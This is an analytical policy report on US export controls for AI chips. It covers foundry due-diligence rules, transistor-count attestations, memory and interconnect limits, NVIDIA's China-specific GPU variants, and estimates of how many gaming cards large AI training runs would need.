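BIS concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds, and the flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips. It also reported persistent efforts to evade the controls.

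### The 2025 presumption

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 starts from the opposite assumption. A foundry or packaging company exporting a logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a *and* that it was designed or marketed for datacentres. The presumption covers every current graphics card and the main processor of almost any recent phone. A company that cannot rebut it must follow the licence requirements for the strictest class.

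There were originally three ways to rebut it:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it isn't in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same attestation.

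Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Tesla and NXP. Authorised designers haven't been vetted, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partner countries and have no parent in a D:5 country. The foundry must also report on them to BIS every quarter. The report lists products and quantities and includes a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether it lacks a website, whether its order is too large for a company of its size and whether it is paying more than the market price.

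Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied to become approved, and only for 180 days.

### How to count transistors

The transistor limit applies to the final package and counts all its advanced logic dies together, so splitting a product into several small dies doesn't avoid it. The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text omits 2028, so under a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year, though BIS presumably meant 35 billion to continue.

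BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the count with the packaging company. The rule allows two methods of counting:

1. Multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. BIS accepts that the result may be far above the true count, but a die that passes on this basis is certain to be under the limit.
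2. For borderline cases, estimate the real number from the design file with standard verification software.

Estimating a die's transistor count from its area can give a different classification from using the actual count. AD106, the die in NVIDIA's RTX 4060 Ti gaming card, covers about 188 square millimetres and has 22.9 billion transistors. Assuming a process density of 170 million transistors per square millimetre, the area method would give 32 billion, and the die would fail. The foundry would then need to analyse the design file, which its contract may not allow.

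### Three gaming dies under the presumption

The table applies the limits to the true transistor counts of three NVIDIA dies, none of which uses HBM.

| Die | Transistors | Under the limit in 2026? | In 2027? | From 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 (RTX 4090, L40S) | 76.3 billion | no | no | no |
| AD104 (RTX 4070, L4) | 35.8 billion | no | no | yes |
| AD106 (RTX 4060 Ti) | 22.9 billion | yes | yes | yes |

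AD102 has too many transistors to be cleared by a transistor count, so the foundry needs NVIDIA's attestation. NVIDIA could give one for dies that will become RTX 4090 Ds, but not for dies that will become RTX 4090s or L40Ss, because both of those products are in 3A090.a. However, NVIDIA sorts dies partly by their defects, so when a wafer leaves the foundry, NVIDIA may not yet know which card each die will go into.

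In practice, it is probably easier to treat the whole wafer as controlled. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception lets companies ship 3A090.a chips for development, production or storage without a licence, if the recipient is a private company outside the D:5 countries and has no parent there. Since January 2025, chips in this class have qualified only if an approved or authorised designer designed them, and NVIDIA is on the approved list. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule keeps this exception. An AD102 wafer could therefore still go to a packaging plant in Malaysia without a licence, even though 3A090.a chips now otherwise need one to go there.

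AD104 is harder to classify than its size suggests. The rule requires the designer to attest to TPP and density, but those numbers aren't enough here, because only the datacentre test keeps the RTX 4070 out of 3A090.a. NVIDIA would also have to show that the dies were for gaming cards and not for the L4. The numbers are enough for AD106, because the RTX 4060 Ti has a TPP of only about 1,400.

If a small company without approved or authorised status had designed the same three dies, it could get the AD106 cleared by having an approved company package it. Its foundry would have to follow the datacentre chip licence rules for the other two, but for the AD104 only until 2029.

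### How well do transistors stand in for performance?

Transistor count does not predict a product's TPP very well, at least for large dies. The H100's die has 80 billion transistors, only 5% more than AD102, the die used in both the L40 and the L40S, but the H100's TPP is 2.7 times that of the L40S. A gaming die uses many of its transistors for graphics and cache, while the H100 uses more of them for multiplying matrices. Transistor count also cannot reflect the twofold difference in TPP between the L40 and the L40S, because they share a die.

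The limit of 30 billion transistors can also be too high. A chip with that many transistors and as much TPP per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over 4,800. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip, and this may be true of the chips that companies actually order. But an attestation only removes the presumption, so the ordinary rules still apply if the finished product meets the 3A090 thresholds.

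The transistor count works as a quick first filter for clearing small chips and referring large ones to someone who knows their real performance. It can't distinguish a gaming die from a datacentre die, and a shared die is used in both kinds of product.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption but removes some of the ways to rebut it. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, neither kind of transistor attestation is now available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus the five, including Malaysia, that the same rule added to the licence requirements. These designers can use only the attestation from an approved or authorised designer.

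A company headquartered in Malaysia can't be authorised, because Malaysia isn't in either group of partner countries. It has to become approved instead, which means several US agencies review its compliance record, its business relationships and its country's export controls. Before November, a Malaysian company with a chip the size of AD106 needed only an approved packaging company to confirm the transistor count.

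Chinese designers appear to have no way left to get their chips cleared. The January 2025 rule already barred companies headquartered in D:5 countries from both approved and authorised status, but a foundry or approved packaging company could still clear their smaller chips by counting transistors. If 이's account is right, a foundry must now treat even a modest phone or car chip for a Chinese customer as a controlled datacentre chip. Morrison Foerster describe the change more generally, as a narrowing that depends on where the designer is located or where its parent is headquartered.

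BIS says the amendment is meant to give the US government "critical oversight" of companies from these countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The aim has also been described as stopping Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through firms in third countries.

### Is the presumption worth its cost?

The main gain is that a foundry must now treat an advanced die as restricted unless it has evidence otherwise, and a customer's word alone isn't enough. The evidence must come from a company that BIS has vetted, a company whose orders the foundry reports to BIS, or whoever packages the chip. This seems a real improvement in the case BIS had in mind, where an unfamiliar customer misdescribes its own design.

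The presumption has much less effect on gaming cards, because it binds only foundries and packaging companies. Once NVIDIA has the finished cards, the product test applies again, and that test leaves a gap for cards such as the RTX 4070 Ti.

BIS expected the cost to be small. Only a few foundries can make such chips, and most of their revenue comes from designers in Taiwan and the partner countries, who could continue without a licence. Most big makers of phone, car and gaming chips are on the approved list. The burden falls on smaller designers, who according to 이 were the main users of the transistor attestations.

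The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body, set out its objections in *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025). Some concern chips that could hardly matter for AI. Several customers often share one wafer to make prototypes, perhaps a few hundred dies of each design. SIA wanted these prototypes exempted, along with the chips that foundries make to test their own processes. It also proposed exempting all chips with fewer than ten billion transistors or, if necessary, only those that also lack HBM or an equivalent such as direct links between dies.

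Other objections are about whether anyone can follow the procedure as written. When a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry may need the packaging company's attestation before shipping the wafer. The packaging company hasn't received the dies yet, so it can attest only to what it plans to do. SIA also asked whether to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the chip's layers even during manufacturing. The rule refers to "active and passive" transistors and doesn't mention dummies.

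BIS has since given designers more time but has not granted these exemptions. Its April 2026 amendment changed only the dates, and BIS expected this change to lead to about 20 more approved designers. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions fewer ways to rebut the presumption and does not mention an exemption for small chips.

That makes SIA's objections more serious than they were in 2025, because some designers can no longer rely on a transistor count. Tan (2026), in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*, reported in October that Malaysian companies had joined a programme for designing chips on a 2-nanometre process. Every logic chip made on that process falls under the presumption, however small. Companies like these can ask BIS for changes until the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

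Exempting chips with fewer than ten billion transistors looks like the easiest concession, since such a chip would reach a TPP of only about 2,000 even if it matched the H100's TPP per transistor. The exemption would help designers of small chips for cars and household devices, but not designers of high-end phone processors, since Apple's A17 Pro already had 19 billion transistors in 2023.

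## Would limits on memory or interconnect separate the tiers better?

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only arithmetic performance. A GPU also has to store a model, move the model's numbers into its computing units and, in a large training run, exchange results with other GPUs. US rules have at different times limited interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and they could also limit memory capacity.

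### What memory and interconnect do

Memory capacity determines how large a model fits on one GPU. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common way of training stores 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (which shows how to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. At that rate, a 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold at most two billion parameters and a 96 GB card six billion, so developers split larger models across many GPUs. A finished model takes up much less memory. At four bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB, which is slightly too much for the RTX 5090 but fits easily on the 96 GB card.

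Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a GPU can read its memory, and it matters most for running a model. A language model usually generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU may have to read all the model's parameters for each token. A GPU that reads 1,792 GB a second and must read 14 GB of parameters for each token can generate at most 128 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Answering many users at once is more efficient because the GPU can read the parameters once for all of them.

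A moderate cut in memory bandwidth slows training much less than it slows a chatbot with one user, because a GPU processes thousands of tokens together in training. With 16-bit numbers and 32-bit sums, the RTX 5090 can do about 117 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck above about 117 tokens at a time. Some steps in training still depend on memory speed.

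Interconnect matters when many GPUs train one model, but a card that runs a small model on its own needs almost none. In the simplest training arrangement, each GPU processes different text, and the GPUs average their gradients after every step. For a model with a billion parameters, each GPU has to send about 4 GB per step, which takes about 60 milliseconds through a PCIe 5.0 slot and about 9 milliseconds over the H100's NVLink.

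A limit on interconnect would therefore mainly affect large training runs, while limits on memory would mainly affect running models.

### Where products with the same die differ

Memory capacity is the only one of these three specifications that clearly separates gaming cards from datacentre cards with the same die. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has about 1.2 times the TPP of the RTX 5090 but three times the memory. The L40S has 1.1 times the TPP of the RTX 4090 and twice the memory. Memory chips sit on the circuit board beside the die, so NVIDIA can add memory without changing the die. It raised the memory of the RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card, from 48 GB to 72 GB without changing the card's computing power or memory interface, according to ITdaily's *NVIDIA Launches RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU with 72 GB GDDR7 Memory*.

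A memory bandwidth limit low enough to cover the server card would also cover the RTX 5090, because the server card has 1,597 GB a second, 11% less than the RTX 5090. The L40S also has less bandwidth than the RTX 4090. The number of memory connections on the die limits bandwidth, and games need fast memory too, so NVIDIA has little reason to reduce it on its best gaming cards.

An interconnect limit can't separate the gaming, workstation and server cards that use the GB202 die, because they all use PCIe 5.0, which carries about 128 GB a second counting both directions. It can separate all of them from the H100, whose NVLink carries 900 GB a second.

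### The interconnect limit of 2022

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB a second, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 met both conditions.

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chip could escape it by falling short of one. NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 by reducing the interconnect speed while keeping the arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside them as basically identical to the originals. NVIDIA also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

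The effect of a slower link on training depends on how long GPUs spend waiting for data from each other. Suppose an H100 cluster spends 10% of its time waiting for data over NVLink. Cutting the link from 900 to 400 GB a second makes that wait 2.25 times as long, so each step takes 12.5% longer and training throughput falls by about 11%. For the A800, whose link was cut from 600 to 400, the same assumption gives a fall of about 5%. Engineers can often reduce the loss by overlapping communication with computation, but a run that relies heavily on NVLink would lose more.

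BIS concluded that the cut had achieved little. It believed that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reports. The later experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives this view some support. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to compensate for the slower links. That took skilled engineers, so the limit made training harder, but it didn't prevent the training that BIS was worried about.

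In October 2023, BIS removed the interconnect criterion and added one for performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes both changes as a response to workarounds. To estimate the effect of the stricter rules, Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300, NVIDIA's fastest datacentre GPU of 2025, with the best GPU that NVIDIA could export under each set of rules. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the best GPU exportable under the 2022 rule, and 23.6 times that of the best GPU exportable under the rules of early 2025.

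The 2022 rule had one advantage for gamers, because it did not restrict the RTX 4090. The card's TPP was above 4,800, but its PCIe link was far below 600 GB a second. The same was true of the L40S, which NVIDIA sells for datacentres. The rule therefore separated chips by link speed, and it permitted every product with a shared die.

BIS could have lowered the limit instead of removing it. A limit of 200 GB a second would have covered the A800 and H800 without affecting gaming cards, and a developer restricted to links slower than that would have had a harder time. The lower limit might not have lasted, though, because the speed of the standard PCIe slot roughly doubles with each version. A full-size PCIe 6.0 slot carries about 256 GB a second, so future gaming cards could exceed the limit just by using one.

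### Gaming cards cut to fit the limit

The RTX 4090's TPP is 10% above the limit for non-datacentre products. For the Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, NVIDIA cut the active SMs from 128 to 114, which brought the card below the limit without changing its memory or bandwidth. Tests by other websites found the card roughly 10% slower in AI work and 5% slower in games, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* (2024), but some owners recovered the lost speed.

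The RTX 5090 exceeded the limit by about 40%. For the RTX 5090 D, NVIDIA kept all the active cores and reduced only the AI performance. The advertised figure fell from 3,352 trillion operations a second to 2,375, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. Those figures are for sparse 4-bit operations, so the new TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4, or 4,750. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that gaming performance was the same as on the RTX 5090.

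It is unclear how much this slowed training. The usual training mode, 16-bit numbers with 32-bit sums, already ran at half speed on the RTX 5090 and would have scored only about 3,350 by itself. NVIDIA could therefore have met the limit by slowing only the modes above it, which would not have slowed training in the usual mode. If it instead slowed all tensor-core modes in proportion, training arithmetic became 29% slower.

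In August 2025, NVIDIA replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same arithmetic speed but a quarter less memory and bandwidth. The table compares all five changes. The losses for the A800 and H800 are based on the assumption that the original cluster spent 10% of its time waiting for NVLink.

| Original | Version for China | Cut | Unchanged | Likely loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
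| A100 | A800 | NVLink from 600 to 400 GB/s | TPP of 4,992 | about 5% |
| H100 | H800 | NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s; 64-bit arithmetic | TPP of about 15,800 | about 11% |
| RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | TPP from 5,285 to 4,707 | 24 GB, 1,008 GB/s | about 10% |
| RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750 | 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | 0–29%, depending on the mode |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D V2 | memory from 32 to 24 GB; bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s | TPP of 4,750 | small if the model fits; up to 25% in steps limited by bandwidth |

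The figure for the RTX 4090 D comes from tests of AI work in general, and the others are estimates from the specifications. None of these cuts looks large enough to stop a determined developer, who could make up for a 10% loss by buying 11% more cards.

### Did the RTX 5090 D V2 respond to a bandwidth limit?

Limits on memory or interconnect would probably separate the tiers better, but the public evidence is circumstantial. After the 2023 rule dropped the interconnect criterion and relied on arithmetic performance, NVIDIA designed another datacentre chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have come under 3A090. But its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB a second was higher than the H100's, which made it good at running models. In April 2025, the US government sent licensing notices that covered the H20 and used bandwidth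 as a criterion.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China* reported that these restrictions appeared to extend to the RTX 5090 D, and that NVIDIA was therefore preparing a version with lower bandwidth. The specifications fit this account, because NVIDIA cut only the memory and left arithmetic performance unchanged, which would make little sense if TPP had been the problem.

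But this isn't confirmation. TrendForce relayed press speculation at the time that either computing power or memory bandwidth might have been too high. BIS does not appear to have published the notices, so it is hard to check whether 1,792 GB a second was above the limit and 1,344 below it. The lower figure isn't distinctive either. It results from connecting 12 memory channels instead of 16, and NVIDIA lists the same figure for the RTX PRO 5000, which it also sells outside China.

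Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, argues that the V2's smaller memory makes it unsuitable for serious AI training or for running models. That seems too strong. The V2 has as much memory as the RTX 4090 and a third more bandwidth, and BIS considers that someone with enough resources could use chips of the RTX 4090's class for large-scale training.

It is unclear whether Chinese gamers can still buy the V2. Peddie reports that Chinese customs told manufacturers in May 2026 that it would not approve imports of the card. A month later, the graphics card maker Colorful said that China had never banned the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

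### The rule of January 2026

The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth a criterion for licence decisions in the published regulations. It allows case-by-case licences to China and Macau for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes both the HBM in chips like the H100 and GDDR, the ordinary graphics memory on gaming cards. The rule leaves the 3A090 thresholds unchanged, so the new limits affect only how BIS treats products that already need a licence.

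The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS seems to have drawn the limits around the AMD chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB a second.

Applicants have to meet a long list of conditions:

- **Specifications.** They report TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of memory packaged with the chip, and power use at full speed. They must also explain any change since the product's launch.
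- **US supply.** They report how many units they have shipped to US customers. They certify that exports won't delay US orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since its launch.
- **Military and weapons uses.** The chips can't go to military or military-intelligence users, to parties on certain US restriction lists, or into nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. These users can't have remote access either.
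- **Customer checks.** The company receiving the chips must describe how it screens its own customers. The applicant lists intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with a parent company there.
- **Cloud services.** A recipient that rents out the chips can't pass on the parameters of models trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. It also can't give barred users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.
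- **Physical security.** The applicant describes how the recipient protects the chips.
- **Laboratory tests.** Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States checks every shipment against the application. The laboratory can test a sample, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time.

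The test prevents an exporter from relying on a data sheet alone. It also makes these exports more expensive, because most of the chips are made abroad and have to enter the United States for testing. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, note that a 25% tariff would presumably apply when they arrive. They also report that the Chinese government told several companies it would not approve H200 imports, with exceptions such as those for research institutions, so China may block sales that BIS has licensed.

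The volume cap also prevents a company from using this route for a weaker datacentre product designed specially for China, such as NVIDIA's H800 or H20. If NVIDIA has sold 100,000 units of a server card for use in the United States, it can send at most 50,000 to China. A card that it sells only in China has no US sales, so its cap is zero.

### Would the new measures sort products by use?

The TPP and bandwidth limits would not separate the tiers better, because every gaming, workstation and server card with a GB202 or AD102 die is far below both. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, for example, reaches only 38% of the TPP limit and 25% of the bandwidth limit. BIS chose the limits to separate the H200 from newer datacentre chips such as the B300, which they do.

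The reporting requirements also have a gap. Applicants must report the capacity of "copackaged" memory, such as HBM, but the rule classes GDDR as memory outside the package. A server card with 96 GB of GDDR would therefore seem to have no copackaged capacity to report, even though memory capacity is the specification that best distinguishes it from a gaming card. Applicants do have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

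The conditions on customers distinguish between uses better than either technical limit does, because they concern who will use the chips and for what. But they apply only when an exporter needs a licence, so they don't affect workstation or gaming cards that 3A090 doesn't cover.

### How close to gaming cards should a limit be?

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so a limit on it can miss chips such as NVIDIA's RTX PRO 5500. This workstation card complies with the export rules, and HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) reports that it has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory. That is slightly more memory than an H100 has. Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards for over $35 billion, mainly to run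 models. Large memory is especially valuable for that use.

A limit on memory capacity would catch this card. A 40 GB limit, for example, would exempt the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but cover all the workstation and datacentre cards discussed so far that use the same dies. It would separate the tiers much more cleanly than a limit on TPP, bandwidth or interconnect. BIS would have to combine it with a minimum arithmetic speed, because an ordinary desktop computer can have 128 GB of memory and still be useless for large-scale AI.

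A 40 GB memory limit would treat an engineer's workstation card like a server card, and it would miss the L4, a datacentre card with only 24 GB. It might also soon affect gamers, because the memory of NVIDIA's best gaming card grew from 24 to 32 GB in one generation. And NVIDIA could sell a card with slightly less than 40 GB, which would still be useful for running smaller models.

Any numerical limit involves this trade-off. If BIS lowered the TPP limit for non-datacentre products from 4,800 to 3,000, the limit would cover the RTX 5080, NVIDIA's second-best gaming card. If BIS raised it to 7,000, gamers in China could buy an ordinary RTX 5090 without special approval, but NVIDIA could also sell workstation cards there with almost 50% more TPP than it can now. Makers can adjust speed and memory in small steps, so they can design a product to fall just below almost any limit.

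The limit still has some use. To stay below 4,800, NVIDIA had to remove 11% of the RTX 4090's TPP and 29% of the RTX 5090's. If the next top gaming card would otherwise score 9,000, the same limit would require a 47% cut. A fixed limit therefore becomes more effective against the best cards as they improve, but it also takes more away from gamers, unless NVIDIA can reduce AI performance without slowing games, as it did with the RTX 5090 D.

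BIS has generally argued for covering more chips when products below its limits proved useful. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said it widened 3A090 in 2023 because some of these products were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Its 2026 rule allows more exports of powerful chips but limits volumes and requires tests and checks on users. BIS says these conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

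NVIDIA has designed products to comply with each version of the rules and, according to Stan's headline, blames "outdated" curbs for the current situation. Its criticism of the criteria has some merit, because the rules can block a small L4 while allowing a workstation card with 84 GB of memory. But rules that accounted for memory capacity might well be stricter for NVIDIA.

Limited production currently restricts sales of the RTX PRO 5500 more than the rules do. One source of the reports Stan cites said NVIDIA had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, and another said NVIDIA could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

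## Are gaming chips used for AI training, and at what scale?

Researchers and small companies train AI models on gaming cards, but the runs with published details are small. The largest of these that relied heavily on gaming cards used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is roughly 325 times less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the lower of two compute thresholds in AI laws (discussed in the next section).

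### Where gaming cards turn up

The best-documented case comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch on RTX 5090s. The team used 24 cards for about ten days and then 96 for about seven, processing 1.4 trillion tokens. They could not use NVIDIA's datacentre Blackwell chips because of policy and cost. Yanfu Investments, a Chinese investment firm, provided computing resources. The model comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on the tests the team chose.

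Luo and colleagues estimate the computing cost at about $6,900, at 31 cents per card per hour. By similar accounting, they estimate that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost over $1.5 million. The gap is only partly due to cheap cards, because the team also saved money by using a different optimiser and lower-precision arithmetic, and by choosing and ordering the data carefully.

Some projects need only one gaming card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours for $49, or 33 cents an hour. In the project's speed test, the RTX 4090 did the same work almost twice as fast as an NVIDIA A40, an older datacentre card with twice the memory. The job needed only about 15 GB, so the A40's extra memory went unused.

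Both projects therefore valued a top gaming card at about a third of a dollar an hour, which a university department or a hobbyist can afford. These prices are weak evidence of how many gaming cards are available to rent, or how many of them are used for AI work.

There is also little evidence about large Chinese datacentres. Large Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500 show demand for cards outside the datacentre category, but these are workstation cards rather than gaming cards, and the orders are mainly for running models rather than training them.

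### The October 2026 smuggling charges

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company. A federal indictment charges him with smuggling more than $300 million of export-controlled servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The servers contained US-made GPUs of a kind commonly used for AI. The department's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026) lists three counts: conspiracy to violate export control law, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations.

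Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reported that the two gaming cards feature in the alleged scheme. This is legally plausible because servers containing RTX 4090s have needed US clearance to go to China since November 2023. The $300 million figure is not the value of the gaming cards alone.

The alleged smuggling described in Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, does not appear to have involved RTX 5090s. The alleged conduct ran from 2023 to 2024, and the RTX 5090 only went on sale in January 2025. Kovar also reports one alleged order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. Eight RTX 5090s at their launch price would cost about $16,000, and the rest of the server wouldn't come close to making up the difference, so that order, at least, looks like one for datacentre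 GPUs. The case is evidence of Chinese demand for restricted servers in general, but it gives no usable figure for gaming cards or for what the buyers did with them.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

How much gaming cards matter depends on the kind of AI work.

Training a model from scratch takes by far the most computing in one connected job. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

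A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. They then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens, which took about 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or little more than 1% as much. Running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 96 RTX 5090s could do that fine-tuning in about nine days but would need almost two years for the original training.

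Fine-tuning can use much less memory than training every parameter. In LoRA, a popular method, the developer leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 235 billion parameters on a server with eight RTX 4090s. The server had 800 GB of ordinary memory to hold what didn't fit on the cards. In the experiments that trained every parameter, the largest model had 32 billion.

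Running a model is the easiest work to split across cards, because cards that serve different users don't need to exchange data. If each card can hold the model, ten thousand cards in separate buildings can process as many queries as ten thousand in one hall.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running one. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. Producing the attempts is the same work as running a model, so gaming cards with slow links could do it while better-connected chips adjust the parameters. As developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a count of cards that could train a model from scratch will leave out more of what gaming cards can contribute.

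### How many cards would a large run need?

The number of cards follows from four inputs:

*cards = training compute ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)*

Utilisation is the share of a card's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a 90-day run, or 7.776 million seconds. For the RTX 5090, it uses the halved rate for 16-bit numbers with 32-bit sums.

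| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | 209.5 | 989.5 |
| Cards for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 15,300 | about 3,250 |
| Power draw of those cards | 8.8 MW | 2.3 MW |
| Memory of those cards | 490 TB | 260 TB |
| Cards for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 153,000 | about 32,500 |
| Power draw of those cards | 88 MW | 23 MW |

The power figures use 575 watts for an RTX 5090 and 700 for an H100, and they leave out cooling and the rest of the servers.

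At the launch price of $1,999, 15,300 RTX 5090s cost about $31 million. An H100 is 4.7 times as fast, so it would have to cost less than about $9,400 to be better value on arithmetic speed alone, and H100s have typically sold for well over twice that. At the rental price of 31 cents an hour that Luo and colleagues used, the 10<sup>25</sup> run costs about $10 million on RTX 5090s, and H100s would have to rent for less than $1.46 an hour to make it cheaper.

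Electricity narrows the gap only a little. The gaming cards would use about 14 million kilowatt-hours more over the 90 days, which adds $1.4 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Other costs are harder to estimate. With eight cards in each server, the buyer needs about 1,900 servers instead of 400, along with the space, networking and staff to run them. Even so, cost doesn't seem to prevent a gaming-card run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since a developer that could afford the H100s could probably afford the RTX 5090s.

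The number of cards also has a precedent. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which is about one every three hours. If gaming cards failed at the same rate, a run on 15,300 of them would be interrupted about as often, and a run on 153,000 would be interrupted every 20 minutes.

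Utilisation is the least reliable input. Developers have reached much more than 40% on small models. The *Asuka-FM* run reached 51% on its RTX 4090. *Quartet II* (2026) reports 92% for a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on a single RTX 5090, a setup that needs no communication between cards.

The 16-bit rate may also be the wrong baseline. Luo and colleagues used FP8 for most of their matrix multiplications, and their published figures imply that each card averaged about 207 trillion operations a second, which is almost the full rated 16-bit speed and about half the rated FP8 speed. Cards that sustained this speed in a large run would reduce the number of cards needed for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to about 6,200. *LLMQ* (2025), which covers software for training on gaming cards, suggests a smaller gain from FP8, of about 50% in training speed for sufficiently large models. *Quartet II*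 reports 52,000 tokens a second on the RTX 5090 with 4-bit numbers, compared with 28,000 at 16 bits.

On paper, FP8 speeds up H100s by the same factor as gaming cards, so H100s keep their lead. But the absolute number of gaming cards matters more to a regulator, and it could plausibly be less than half of 15,300.

### What memory and slow links change

Those high figures all come from models with two billion parameters or fewer. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be far larger. Under a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have about 290 billion parameters and be trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

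At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of that model takes up 4.6 terabytes during training, not counting intermediate results. Holding one copy would take at least 145 RTX 5090s, compared with 58 H100s. The gaming cluster has more memory in total but less on each card, so more data has to move between cards.

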